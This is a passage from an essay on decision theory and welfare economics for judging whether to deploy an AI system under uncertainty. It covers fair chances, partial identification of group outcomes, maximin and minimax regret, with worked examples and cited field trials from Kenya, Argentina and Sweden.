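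Many people would rank a shared disaster as the worst case. Fleurbaey thinks this intuition comes from the fear that a catastrophe will also harm later generations, who should then be included in the evaluation. By the same reasoning, if a simultaneous failure of an AI system would overwhelm a hospital, the evaluator should count that harm in the outcomes for that state.

An evaluator may know how often a system fails each user but not whether the failures will coincide, as they would if a faulty update reached everyone at once. In the example, the expected ee could then be anywhere from 30 to 40. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) shows that sharing a risk more equally generally increases this kind of ambiguity. If one of the two people is certain to lose 40 points and the other is safe, the total loss is 40. If each has a 50% chance of losing 40, the total might always be 40, or it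 might be 0 half the time and 80 the other half.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published an objection to Harsanyi that also applies to Fleurbaey's rule. Suppose a decision maker has one indivisible prize, worth 4 points, and can either give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. Either way, one person ends up with 4 points and the other with 0, so the rule treats the two options as equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

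Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance has value, losing a fair lottery is better than never having been considered, and Bob's score should reflect this. The objection disappears once scores include the value of a fair chance. But Fleurbaey gives no method for deciding how many points it is worth, and he acknowledges that a full theory should deal with fairness explicitly. Mongin and Pivato conclude that an ex ante egalitarian would still find Fleurbaey's ranking unsatisfactory.

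The disagreement is about dominance. Suppose that holding the lottery reduces the prize to 3.9. Someone who values fair chances might still prefer the lottery, but its final distribution is worse however the coin lands. Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who knows the true state and agrees with the decision maker about which final distributions are better. If this adviser would recommend the same option in every state, the decision maker should choose it. A defender of fair chances can answer that the adviser compares only the final distributions, and that how they came about also matters.

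Pluralist egalitarians think it is unfair for people to have unequal prospects, and also unfair for them to end up unequal. They would rather toss a coin than give Ann the prize outright, and would prefer an equal division to either if the total were the same. In the running example, suppose two versions of deployment to all have the same ee, but one puts group B at risk and the other puts a random fifth of users at risk. If the bad state has a probability of 60%, the expected outcome in the first version is 32 for members of group B and 70 for everyone else. In the second, it is 62.4 for all users. A pluralist would consider the first version worse, as would many people who worry about AI systems that discriminate.

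Saito (2017), in *Social Preferences under Uncertainty*, proposed a model in which a single parameter sets the weight of equal expected payoffs relative to equal final payoffs. Fleurbaey argues that mixtures of ex ante and ex post criteria combine the drawbacks of both. An evaluator who gives any separate weight to prospects will sometimes choose an option that turns out worse in every state, as with the costly lottery. Counting fair chances as part of the outcomes avoids this, but the evaluator must still decide how much a fair chance is worth.

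### People the system does not affect

Fleurbaey takes a different objection more seriously. A developer usually has data only on its own users, and under uncertainty, leaving out the people whom the system does not affect can change the ranking of the options. This can happen because the evaluator converts the average of f(y) back into an outcome separately for each state. If the state were known, leaving these people out would not change the ranking under a measure like Atkinson's, because they add the same amount to the average under every option.

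When only users were counted, minimax regret picked deploying to all over the status quo. Now suppose that users make up a tenth of the population, and that everyone else is at 60 whatever the developer does. The egalitarian-equivalent welfare of the whole population is 59.4 under the status quo, and with deployment it is 58.3 in the bad state and 60.4 in the good one. The largest regret is 1.07 for deployment and 1.04 for the status quo, so minimax regret now picks the status quo, even though nothing has changed for any user.

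The choice switches because a large unaffected group makes the changes in the ee small. Small changes in the ee are almost proportional to changes in the average of −1/y, so choosing by the ee becomes close to choosing by that average.

Fleurbaey shows that inequality aversion conflicts with an axiom that seems reasonable: if part of the population shares an equal risk and nobody else is affected, a higher expected outcome for that part makes the option better. The axiom lets us ignore people who are unaffected and face no risk. His argument uses three prospects that depend on a coin toss. The numbers here are illustrative.

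| Prospect | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes a risk alone | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody takes a risk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both share a risk | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Ann's risk raises her expected outcome to 2.1 and leaves Bob's unchanged, so by the axiom it is better than no risk. No risk is better than the shared risk, which gives both an expected outcome of 1.9, so Ann's risk must be better than the shared one. But at γ = 1 the shared risk has a higher ee whether the coin lands heads (2.9 against 2.86) or tails (0.9 against 0.45), so by dominance it must be at least as good as Ann's. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts both dominance and the new axiom must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected outcomes, with no aversion to inequality in those outcomes.

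He is concerned mainly with past generations, since it seems odd for the welfare of the dead to affect which risks the living should take. He admits there is probably no easy answer, but argues that a comparison with unaffected people can be relevant. A gamble is more worrying if the losers may end up below everyone else than if they would still be better off than others. A developer therefore has a reason to consider people outside its user base, particularly if the users who might lose are already among the worst off in society.

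In the running example, with non-users at 60, minimax regret picks deployment only if users make up at least about 18% of the population. A developer using this rule therefore has to decide whose outcomes to count before comparing the options. That decision does not affect maximin, because unaffected people add the same amount to the average of f(y) in every state and so cannot change which option has the best worst case.

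## What evidence shows about each group and what it leaves open

In the running example, members of group B end up at either 20 or 50 if everyone gets the system. A real evaluator would have to work out such figures from evidence, which can fall short for two reasons. A study may include too few people from group B, in which case a larger one would help. It may also fail to observe some people's outcomes, and a larger study of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty.

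### Sampling error and missing outcomes

A few months after release, a developer asks 300 randomly chosen members of group B how they have fared. Of these, 180 reply, and 70% of those 180 report a good outcome. The other 120 have stopped using the product or ignore the message.

The 70% is subject to sampling error, because a different 300 people would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about 6.7 percentage points either side of it. If the developer surveyed 30,000 people and got the same response rate, the interval would shrink to 0.7 points either side, but outcomes would still be missing for 40% of the sample (12,000 people instead of 120).

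Econometricians call this second difficulty an identification problem, and it leaves the share of group B who did well only partially identified. According to Manski, Koopmans first formalised the distinction in 1949 by asking what a researcher with unlimited data of a given kind still could not know.

Manski's method for finding the range, which he began to develop in 1989, splits the group into people whose outcomes are observed and people whose outcomes are missing:

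share with a good outcome = (share observed × share good among the observed) + (share missing × share good among the missing)

The data reveal everything on the right except the last figure, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the lowest and highest possible answers. If the developer observes 95% of group A and 80% of those people did well, the results for the two groups are:

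- group A: from 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 to 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81
- group B: from 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 to 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82

The width of each range equals the share of outcomes that are missing. Among the people observed, group A is 10 points ahead. In the full groups, A could be anywhere from 6 points behind to 39 points ahead.

### What assumptions add

To get a narrower range from the same data, the developer has to assume something about the people who did not reply. Under Manski's law of decreasing credibility, "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..."

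The most common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it was. Group B's range then narrows to a single figure, 0.70. One weaker assumption, which Dominitz and Manski describe from their work on election polls, limits how far the people who did not respond can differ from those who did. The table uses a limit of 20 points.

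| Assumption about people with missing outcomes | Group A | Group B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.82 | −0.06 to 0.39 |
| They did no better than the people observed | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| They were within 20 points of the people observed | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Missing at random | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Under either of the two middle assumptions, group A does better. Which one is credible depends on why people left. If the system failed them, they probably did no better than those who stayed, but that assumption is wrong if they left because the system had solved their problem. The assumption that data are missing at random is hard to defend in either case. Dominitz and Manski call its widespread use "conventional certitude", meaning that researchers accept it by habit whether or not it is true. Software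 that fills gaps with values from similar users often relies on the same assumption, and the completed data set no longer shows how much was missing.

Many researchers find ranges like 0.42 to 0.82 too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the ranges it produced were too wide to be useful. Manski answers that a wide range accurately reports what the data establish, and that people who disagree about the stronger assumptions needed to narrow it can at least agree on the range itself. Others would put a probability distribution on how the missing people fared, but Dominitz and Manski object for the same reason Manski objects to probabilities over states.

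A developer can also trace a random sample of the people who did not reply, which would turn most of the identification problem into a sampling problem. If the developer reached 80% of that sample, only 8% of group B would remain unaccounted for, and the range would be 8 points wide instead of 40. For a small group, this may be more useful than a much larger survey.

### What would have happened without the system

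These ranges describe how people fare with the system. Its effect also depends on how the same people would have fared without it, which Manski treats as another case of missing outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range if everyone gets the system is as wide as the share of people who did not get it, and the range if nobody gets it is as wide as the share who did. These shares add up to 100%, so the range for the effect is 100 percentage points wide, however many people the study includes.

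*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women in Germany, of whom 260,739 had their scans read with AI support and 201,079 did not. Even a study this large cannot establish whether AI support helped without making assumptions, because the two groups differed. In the AI group, 36.4% of the women had dense breasts, compared with 31.4% in the other group, a difference too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. Any estimate of the effect therefore has to assume that the women were comparable once the researchers had adjusted for density and whatever else they recorded.

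Some assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put the survival rate under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If their patients respond equally well on average, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. An evaluator could combine evidence in the same way from several hospitals that use the same AI system. If the ranges did not overlap, the evaluator would know that the hospitals' patients differed.

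A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because chance decides who gets the system. The missing outcomes are then missing at random, as long as everyone follows their assignment and stays to the end. Dominitz and Manski point out that such trials are rare, and that the A/B tests common in the technology industry have the same problems with people who drop out or do not comply.

A developer who can offer a system but cannot make people use it needs to know the effect of access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports separate effects for access and use. Access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 6.4% in the lowest-performing fifth, 10.9% in the middle fifth and 3.9% in the highest. The estimated effects of use are larger, but they apply only to agents who used the assistant because they had access. Manski argues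 that estimates for such a subgroup do not answer policy questions.

Even a perfect trial does not show how many people the system harmed. Say 50% of a group do well without the system and 45% do well with it. The system may have harmed 5% and helped nobody, or harmed 50% and helped 45%, and the trial results would look the same. This is a problem for a separate rule against making people worse off, but not for egalitarian-equivalent welfare, which depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each option, and a perfect trial does reveal that.

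### Kenya: the same advice, different results

The most direct evidence that an AI system can help some people and harm others comes from a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024) gave 322 owners access to a GPT-4-based adviser they could question over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 ordinary business guides. They then surveyed everyone four times over two months and combined revenue and profits into a single index.

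On average, access made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median lost 0.09 standard deviations (−0.15 to −0.03), equivalent to about 8% of revenue or profit. Owners above the median gained 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a gain of over 15%.

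The loss is better established than the gain. In the published paper's appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons and get p-values of 0.02 for the weaker businesses' loss and 0.09 for the stronger businesses' gain. A summary of their article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), gives the sizes of the loss and the gain without this distinction.

Owners in the two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses who had the adviser were 11.8 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, from a base of 39%. Owners of stronger businesses more often chose suggestions that suited their circumstances, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. This analysis was exploratory, so the evidence that these choices explain the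 difference in results is weaker than the trial's evidence for the difference itself.

The trial identifies the average effect of access on each half of the sample over two months. Few outcomes are missing, because 97% of participants completed every survey. The effect on other Kenyan business owners remains open. Participants had answered a Facebook advertisement and completed three rounds of surveys before the trial began. The typical participant was 26 and had a college degree. If people like them made up a tenth of all struggling owners, Manski's range for a yes-or-no outcome among all struggling owners would be at least 90 percentage points wide. The trial also tested a model from 2023, and a newer one might give weaker businesses better advice, or advice that is harder to misuse.

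The appendix contains enough information for a rough calculation of the ee. Before the trial, average monthly profit was 5% lower in the group that would get the adviser than in the other group. Afterwards it was 1% higher, but the spread of profits had also grown faster in the adviser group. If profits follow a lognormal curve, the ee at γ = 2 was 15% lower in that group before the trial and 19% lower after it, so the ee got worse relative to the other group even though the mean improved. The size of the change in the ee deserves little weight, since the calculation has no margin of error and large gains at the top can pull down the fitted ee, as in the microcredit trials. Its direction agrees with the losses among weaker businesses.

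### Argentina: a smaller gap

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. They gave a randomly selected group of these adults an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.834 among people with more, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.548 to 0.139.

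Everyone then answered further questions without the assistant. People with less education who had used it still scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but 0.200 lower than more educated people who had used it.

The type of task may explain the contrast with Kenya. In Argentina, everybody had the same well-defined problem and the assistant could draft the answer. The business owners in Kenya had to choose which problems to work on and which advice to ignore, and Otis and colleagues think the weaker owners chose badly. The two trials also differ in country, model, outcome and the way they divide people into groups, so comparing them cannot establish that the type of task explains the contrast. They do show that an evaluator cannot assume AI assistance will favour either the stronger or the weaker group.

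The Argentine trial identifies an effect on scores in a task that took about 20 minutes. It contains no data on pay or employment. If employers responded by cutting wages for work that had become easier, people with less education could end up worse off despite their higher scores.

### Sweden: a group nobody recorded

The largest of these trials took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and marked suspicious areas.

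The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial rules out a large increase but does not establish a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and the improvement was consistent across age and breast density. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening caught 71.1% with AI support and 60% without.

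The trial leaves the effect of AI support on ethnic minorities almost entirely open. The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). There were 82 interval cancers among the women with AI support and 93 among the women without it. If a minority made up 10% of each group, its members might have had all of these cancers or none, so their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15.5 per 1,000 with AI support and from 0 to 17.6 without. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out takes knowledge from outside the trial. Enrolling another 100,000 women would not narrow these ranges unless the researchers recorded their ethnicity.

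*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a British study, tested an AI system on 306,839 mammograms from three centres, but used ethnicity data from only one centre, where staff recorded it routinely. Because the study used past scans, it measured the system's accuracy for each group but not its effect on the women.

### Why an accuracy gap is not yet a welfare gap

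Accuracy is easier to measure than welfare, so evaluators often know far more about it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested three language models with 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The researchers put a short invented biography before each question, varying the user's education, command of English or country of origin, and counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. This design isolates how a model responds to a description of the user, but it involves no real users, so it does not measure what people would have done with the answers.

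Accuracy rates don't show how well each group would do without the system. A system might answer 90% of group A's questions correctly and only 75% of group B's. If group A would have found the right answer 85% of the time without it and group B only 50%, group A gains 5 percentage points and group B gains 25. Group B then benefits more even though the system is less accurate for it, and withdrawing the system from group B alone would widen the gap between the groups from 15 points to 40.

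A system can also be equally accurate for two groups but affect their welfare unequally. In Kenya, similar advice was associated with a loss for one group and an apparent gain for the other. The harm from a mistake varies too; for example, a wrong answer about a benefit claim does more damage to someone with no savings.

Short-term results can mislead even when they measure people's performance instead of the system's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. The students' scores on practice problems rose by 48%, but in a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

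A similar question arises in the Swedish trial, where screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers may be ones that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, when treatment might be harder. Some may never have caused symptoms, and treating those women would have harmed them. The value of the higher detection rate to patients depends on how many were of each kind, which two years of follow-up cannot determine.

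### From ranges to a ranking of options

Once the evaluator has an outcome that does measure welfare, a range for each group becomes a range for the ee. Giving everyone with a missing outcome the worst possible value produces the bottom of the range, and giving them the best produces the top. In the survey of group B, suppose a good outcome is worth 60 and a bad one 20. If every missing outcome is between 20 and 60, group B's mean is between 36.8 and 52.8, and its ee at γ = 2 is between 27.8 and 44.1. If missing outcomes could be as low as 5, the bottom of the range falls by 6 points for the mean and by 17.4 for the ee. An evaluator who is averse to inequality therefore needs to find out how badly off the missing people could be, as well as how many there are.

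Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, showed that evidence that gives only a range of possible effects can still produce a partial ranking of policies, settling some comparisons and leaving others open. Which comparisons it settles depends on the assumptions, the available policies and the evaluator's attitude to inequality.

In the running example, the evidence might put group B's outcome between 20 and 50 if everyone gets the system. That range is narrow enough to settle the comparison with the status quo under the mean, but not at γ = 2, where the break-even point is 29. To settle it in favour of deployment, the evaluator would only have to rule out outcomes below 29. The people most likely to be that badly off may be the ones who stopped replying, so tracing them would do more to settle the choice than measuring the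 remaining users more precisely.

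## Maximin and the worst possible state

If the evidence cannot rule out an outcome below 29 for group B, the status quo is better in one state and deployment to all is better in another, at γ = 2. Maximin settles the choice by ranking each option on its worst state alone. For a menu C, a list of states S and a welfare score w(c, s), the rule is:

choose the option c in C with the highest value of min over s in S of w(c, s)

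The table applies maximin to the running example, with the egalitarian equivalent at γ = 2 as the score. The last column gives the lowest outcome for anyone in any state.

| Option | ee, bad state | ee, good state | Worst ee | Lowest individual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 40 |
| Deploy to all | 46.7 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 20 |
| Restrict to A | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 40 |
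| Modify | 56.0 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 36 |

Maximin ranks the status quo above deployment to all because its minimum is higher, 54.5 against 46.7. When all four options are available, maximin selects restricting the system to group A. If nobody can tell who belongs to group B, that restriction is impossible and maximin selects the modified system.

Maximin can favour deployment over the status quo. An evaluator who scored each state by its mean would prefer deploying to all, because the worst mean with the system is 60 and the mean without it is 56. Once the scoring method is chosen, however, maximin ignores the size of the possible gain. Deployment would still lose at γ = 2 if group B's outcome in the good state were 500 instead of 50.

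### The worst state and the worst-off group

In political philosophy, "maximin" also refers to John Rawls's principle that social inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. The minimum in Rawls's principle is taken across people, while in the decision rule it is taken across states. Machine-learning researchers use a minimum across people when they train a model to do well for the group it serves worst.

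The worst state for society may not be the worst state for the worst-off group. Suppose an option leaves group A at 50 and group B at 40 in one state, and group A at 70 and group B at 36 in another. Group B does worse in the second state, but egalitarian-equivalent welfare at γ = 2 is lower in the first, at 47.6 compared with 58.9. Maximin therefore ranks the option by its welfare in the first state, where group A, the larger group, does worse.

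An evaluator can apply both minimums at once by raising γ without limit, so that the ee approaches the worst-off person's outcome. The options then score 40, 20, 40 and 36 (last column of the table). The modified system scores below the status quo, and would do so even if it lowered group B's outcome by only one point and raised group A's by fifty.

The status quo and restriction tie at 40, although restriction makes four-fifths of users better off and nobody worse off. Leximin breaks the tie. *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley, 2022) defines it as a rule that compares the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst-off if those two are level, and so on. With five users, the status quo gives 40, 60, 60, 60 and 60, and restriction gives 40, 70, 70, 70 and 70, so the second comparison favours restriction.

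Under leximin, however, the restricted system's distribution has no egalitarian equivalent. Putting everyone at 40 would be worse than that distribution, and putting everyone at any higher level would be better, so no equal level is equally good. An evaluator who wants a single number for each state can keep γ finite. Restriction then beats the status quo in both states, so the tie doesn't arise.

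### Which states to list

Because maximin depends only on the worst state, adding one state to the list can change the choice. Suppose we add a state in which every version of the system shares a hidden fault that lowers group A to 45. Restriction's worst score would then be 43.9, and the maximin choice would switch back to the status quo. This would happen even if the fault were far-fetched, because maximin doesn't weight the listed states by plausibility. Dominitz and Manski warn against listing too many states as well as too few, but concede that they have no precise test of which states are realistic.

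In a later paper, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) try to make the distinction between possible and impossible states less sharp. They give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possible states. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one. The decision maker multiplies each state's welfare by its weight and then applies a familiar decision rule.

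Multiplying each state's score by its weight works badly for maximin when scores are positive, as egalitarian equivalents are here. A small weight pulls a state's score towards zero, so the least plausible state can look like the worst. If a state has zero weight, every option's worst score is zero, so all the options tie.

Under weighted maximin, giving the bad state more weight can even make a decision maker less cautious. Suppose the good state has a weight of 0.6 and the bad state a weight of 0.5. The lowest weighted score is 27.3 for the status quo and 23.3 for deployment to all, so the decision maker keeps the status quo. If the weight on the bad state rises to 1, the lowest weighted scores become 32.7 and 38.9, and the decision maker deploys to all. Dominitz and Manski set weighted maximin aside for faults of this kind. A decision maker who uses maximin therefore still has to decide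 whether to include or exclude each state.

### The argument for caution

The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve defend a milder form of caution than maximin. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rationality does not require people to go beyond their evidence. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, a decision maker may work with the range.
2. A range of probabilities gives a range of expected values for each option.
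3. When an option has a range of expected values, a decision maker may give more weight to the lower end.

Voorhoeve illustrates this with two patients who have the same disabling illness. Each will have a lifetime well-being of 80 if cured and 30 if not. An established treatment has a 50% chance of curing both and otherwise cures neither, so each patient's expected well-being is 55. A new treatment also cures both or neither, but the evidence shows only that its chance of success is between 20% and 80%, so each patient's expected well-being is between 40 and 70. A decision maker who puts a weight of 0.6 on the lower figure and 0.4 on the higher one values the new treatment at 52, and would accept a loss of up to 3 points per patient to use the established one.

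Maximin is the extreme case, in which the lower end gets all the weight and the evidence does not limit the probabilities at all. The three premises make caution permissible, but they do not support maximin. In the running example, moderate caution is enough to keep the status quo. With a weight of 0.6 on the worse state, deployment to all scores 53.9 and the status quo scores 54.5. Deployment scores higher only if that weight is below about 0.57.

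Caution can also work against equality. When two people at 60 each had a 50% chance of falling to 20, the expected ee was higher if both or neither would fall than if exactly one would. Maximin reverses that ranking, because the worst ee is 20 if both might fall and 30 if exactly one will. In the earthquake example in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, a planner who minimises the worst total loss would fully protect two buildings and sacrifice a third, because all three could be lost if each had a two-thirds chance of surviving.

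### The sure-thing principle

The main objection to the third premise comes from the sure-thing principle, a central axiom of expected utility theory. If two options have the same result in some event, the principle requires a decision maker to rank them by their results outside that event, whatever the shared result is.

Cautious rules violate this. Suppose the decision maker adds a third state to the running example, a flood that the system can neither cause nor prevent and that would leave everyone at 30 with or without it. Maximin, which had preferred the status quo to deployment, is now indifferent, because both have a worst score of 30. The milder rule, with a weight of 0.6 on the worst state and 0.4 on the best, switches from the status quo to deployment, which now scores 43.9 against 39.8.

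Other objections concern decisions made in stages. Bradley reports the Bayesian complaint that people who avoid ambiguity may refuse free information or fail to carry out their own plans. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) makes a related argument against Rowe and Voorhoeve, that a cautious person who expects ambiguity at a later stage will put a lower value on any option that leads to it.

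Voorhoeve accepts that caution conflicts with the sure-thing principle, but argues that no theory can satisfy every attractive principle of rationality. A decision maker must give up either the sure-thing principle or the freedom to be cautious when evidence is limited. The flood example seems to count against giving up the principle. But giving up the freedom to be cautious requires a precise probability of harm to group B, which the data may not support.

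### Can an impartial evaluator be cautious?

Bradley argues that the conflict is sharper when the decision maker acts on behalf of several people. The argument uses three conditions:

- Swapping who gets which outcome makes a distribution neither better nor worse.
- Dominance holds, in the form that Fleurbaey used.
- If one option gives someone a better prospect and nobody a worse one, it is better overall. This applies only when the two options have the same set of outcomes in every state, or when everyone is equal in every state.

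The proof again uses Ellsberg's two urns, one with five black and five white balls and the other with an unknown mix. Under the first option, Jocelyn wins if the ball from the known urn is black and Kit wins if it is white. The second option is the same except that the ball comes from the unknown urn. If ambiguity is bad for people, both have a better prospect with the known urn, so the first option is better by the third condition. But exactly one person wins under either option, whatever the draw, so the options are equally good by the first two conditions. Bradley concludes that ambiguity cannot make a prospect worse for an individual, and then extends the result to society.

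Applying maximin to the ee breaks the third condition. Suppose Ann has 20 in state 1 and 40 in state 2, and Bob has 60 in both. If they swap outcomes in state 2, Bob's worst outcome falls from 60 to 40 and Ann's stays at 20. Under maximin, the swap therefore makes Bob's prospect worse and Ann's no better. But the ee in each state is unchanged, so under maximin society is no worse off.

A defender of maximin can answer that Bob's new uncertainty disappears at the level of society, and limit the third condition to cases in which everyone is equal. Zambrano justifies scoring the distribution first with a theorem that needs only this narrower version. Bradley finds this reply hard to accept, because if uncertainty harms people, the harm to Bob should count whatever happens to Ann. The reply is more convincing if maximin expresses the decision maker's caution about society's total position and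 makes no claim about what is good for Bob. But the defender can then no longer argue that officials should be cautious because the people they serve are.

### When the data make no difference

The most damaging objection to maximin is that it can lead a decision maker to ignore evidence. Savage raised this objection in 1951, Manski repeated it in 2004, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proved a general version. The paper considers a policy maker who must choose a decision rule before seeing noisy estimates, and it follows Wald in judging each rule by the average welfare the rule produces in each state.

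Their theorem has two conditions:

1. In at least one state, the new policy is no better than the status quo.
2. The lowest welfare possible under the status quo is the same whether one looks at all states or only at those in which the new policy is no better.

If both conditions hold, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin rule. In a state where the new policy is no better, no rule can do better than the status quo. By the second condition, those states include (or come arbitrarily close to) the status quo's worst case. So no rule can have a better worst case than always keeping the status quo.

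A numerical example shows how extreme this is. Suppose a trial of deployment to all gives the right answer 99% of the time in either state, and the developer deploys only if the result is favourable. The average ee is then 64.7 in the good state and 54.47 in the bad state, where 1% of trials wrongly lead to deployment. Never deploying gives 54.55 in both states. Under maximin, the developer therefore never deploys, giving up about 10 points in the good state to avoid losing 0.08 in the bad one.

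The theorem assumes that welfare changes linearly with the share of people who receive the new policy. The ee does not, but the conclusion still holds because giving the system to part of the population produces an ee between those of the two options. Zambrano finds the same in a case where each person has two possible outcomes, the status quo is known, and the innovation might fail everybody. Maximin then assigns nobody to the innovation, whether or not the evaluator is averse to inequality.

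Popular support may not change the maximin choice either. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a compulsory vote on a new policy, where everyone's well-being lies between 0 and 1 and everyone votes for whichever policy is better for them. Suppose all voters are at 0.5 now and 99% vote for the change. In the worst case, the supporters each gain almost nothing and the opponents fall to zero, so mean well-being is about 0.495. Because this is below 0.5, maximin keeps the status quo. It would likewise keep the current version of an AI system even if 99% of users surveyed preferred a new one.

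### Which deployments meet the conditions

The first condition often holds for a new system that may harm a group the developer knows little about. In the running example, deployment to all meets this condition at γ = 2. Restriction to group A does not, because that option beats the status quo in both states. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject the restriction.

The second condition holds if the welfare of the status quo is known, as it might be in a hospital with years of good records. It can fail when the status quo is also uncertain. Suppose a court does not know how its judges treat group B without a risk tool. In the state where the tool would harm group B, the judges are fair and the group is at 40 without the tool. In the state where the tool would help, the judges are so biased that the group is at 15 without it. The worst ee is now 37.5 under the status quo and 46.7 with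 the tool, so the maximin choice is to deploy it. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule is a maximin rule and the criterion gives no guidance.

Evidence can still affect a maximin decision if it first rules out some states. In the theorem it rules out none, because a noisy estimate leaves every state possible. In the previous section's identification analysis, data and assumptions together excluded some outcomes, and maximin then compares the lower ends of the remaining ranges.

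This happens in Zambrano's figures for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers observe wages only for participants with jobs, so they can find only a range for the ee of wages. Zambrano bounds it in three ways and treats the bounds as known. The table gives the lowest possible ee, in dollars per hour, about four years after random assignment, and the choice under maximin.

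| Method | γ | Without programme | With programme | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Manski | 0 | 5.4 | 6.1 | Programme |
| Horowitz and Manski | 2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | No programme |
| Lee | 0 | 7.9 | 7.5 | No programme |
| Lee | 2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | No programme |
| Chen and Flores | 0 | 7.9 | 8.3 | Programme |
| Chen and Flores | 2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | Programme |

The Horowitz and Manski method gives the widest ranges, and with those ranges inequality aversion reverses the choice. The Chen and Flores method narrows the ranges enough for the programme to be chosen at both values of γ. A developer who uses maximin can therefore learn from evidence, but only by ruling out some states. That may mean relying on a debatable assumption or ignoring a small risk of sampling error.

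### Irreversible harm and the victims of the status quo

A defender of maximin may argue for keeping a known status quo when a mistake would be irreversible. An organisation that waits can still release a system next year, but it cannot undo a death or give back months spent in jail. This is a good reason to wait for evidence. It gives less support to maximin under the theorem's conditions, because a decision maker who will keep the status quo whatever the data show has nothing to wait for. Also, the outcome scores should already reflect how long a harm lasts.

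The status quo can cause irreversible harm too. A patient who dies because staff missed the signs of sepsis is as badly off as one who dies because a model missed them. Manski distinguishes the error of keeping an inferior option from the error of replacing a better one. When the status quo is known, keeping it rules out the second error but does not limit the first.

Suppose group B is at 20 under the status quo, and deployment to all would move it to either 15 or 50. At γ = 2, the ee is 42.9 without the system and either 40.4 or 64.8 with it. Maximin leaves group B at 20, which avoids a possible loss of 2.5 points in the ee but gives up a possible gain of 22. Minimax regret counts a missed gain as a loss, so it leads to deployment.

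## Minimax regret and the largest possible loss

Minimax regret compares the loss a choice might cause with the gain it might miss. On a menu C, the regret of option c in state s is:

regret(c, s) = max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

The decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this section they must pick one option for everyone rather than divide users between options at random.

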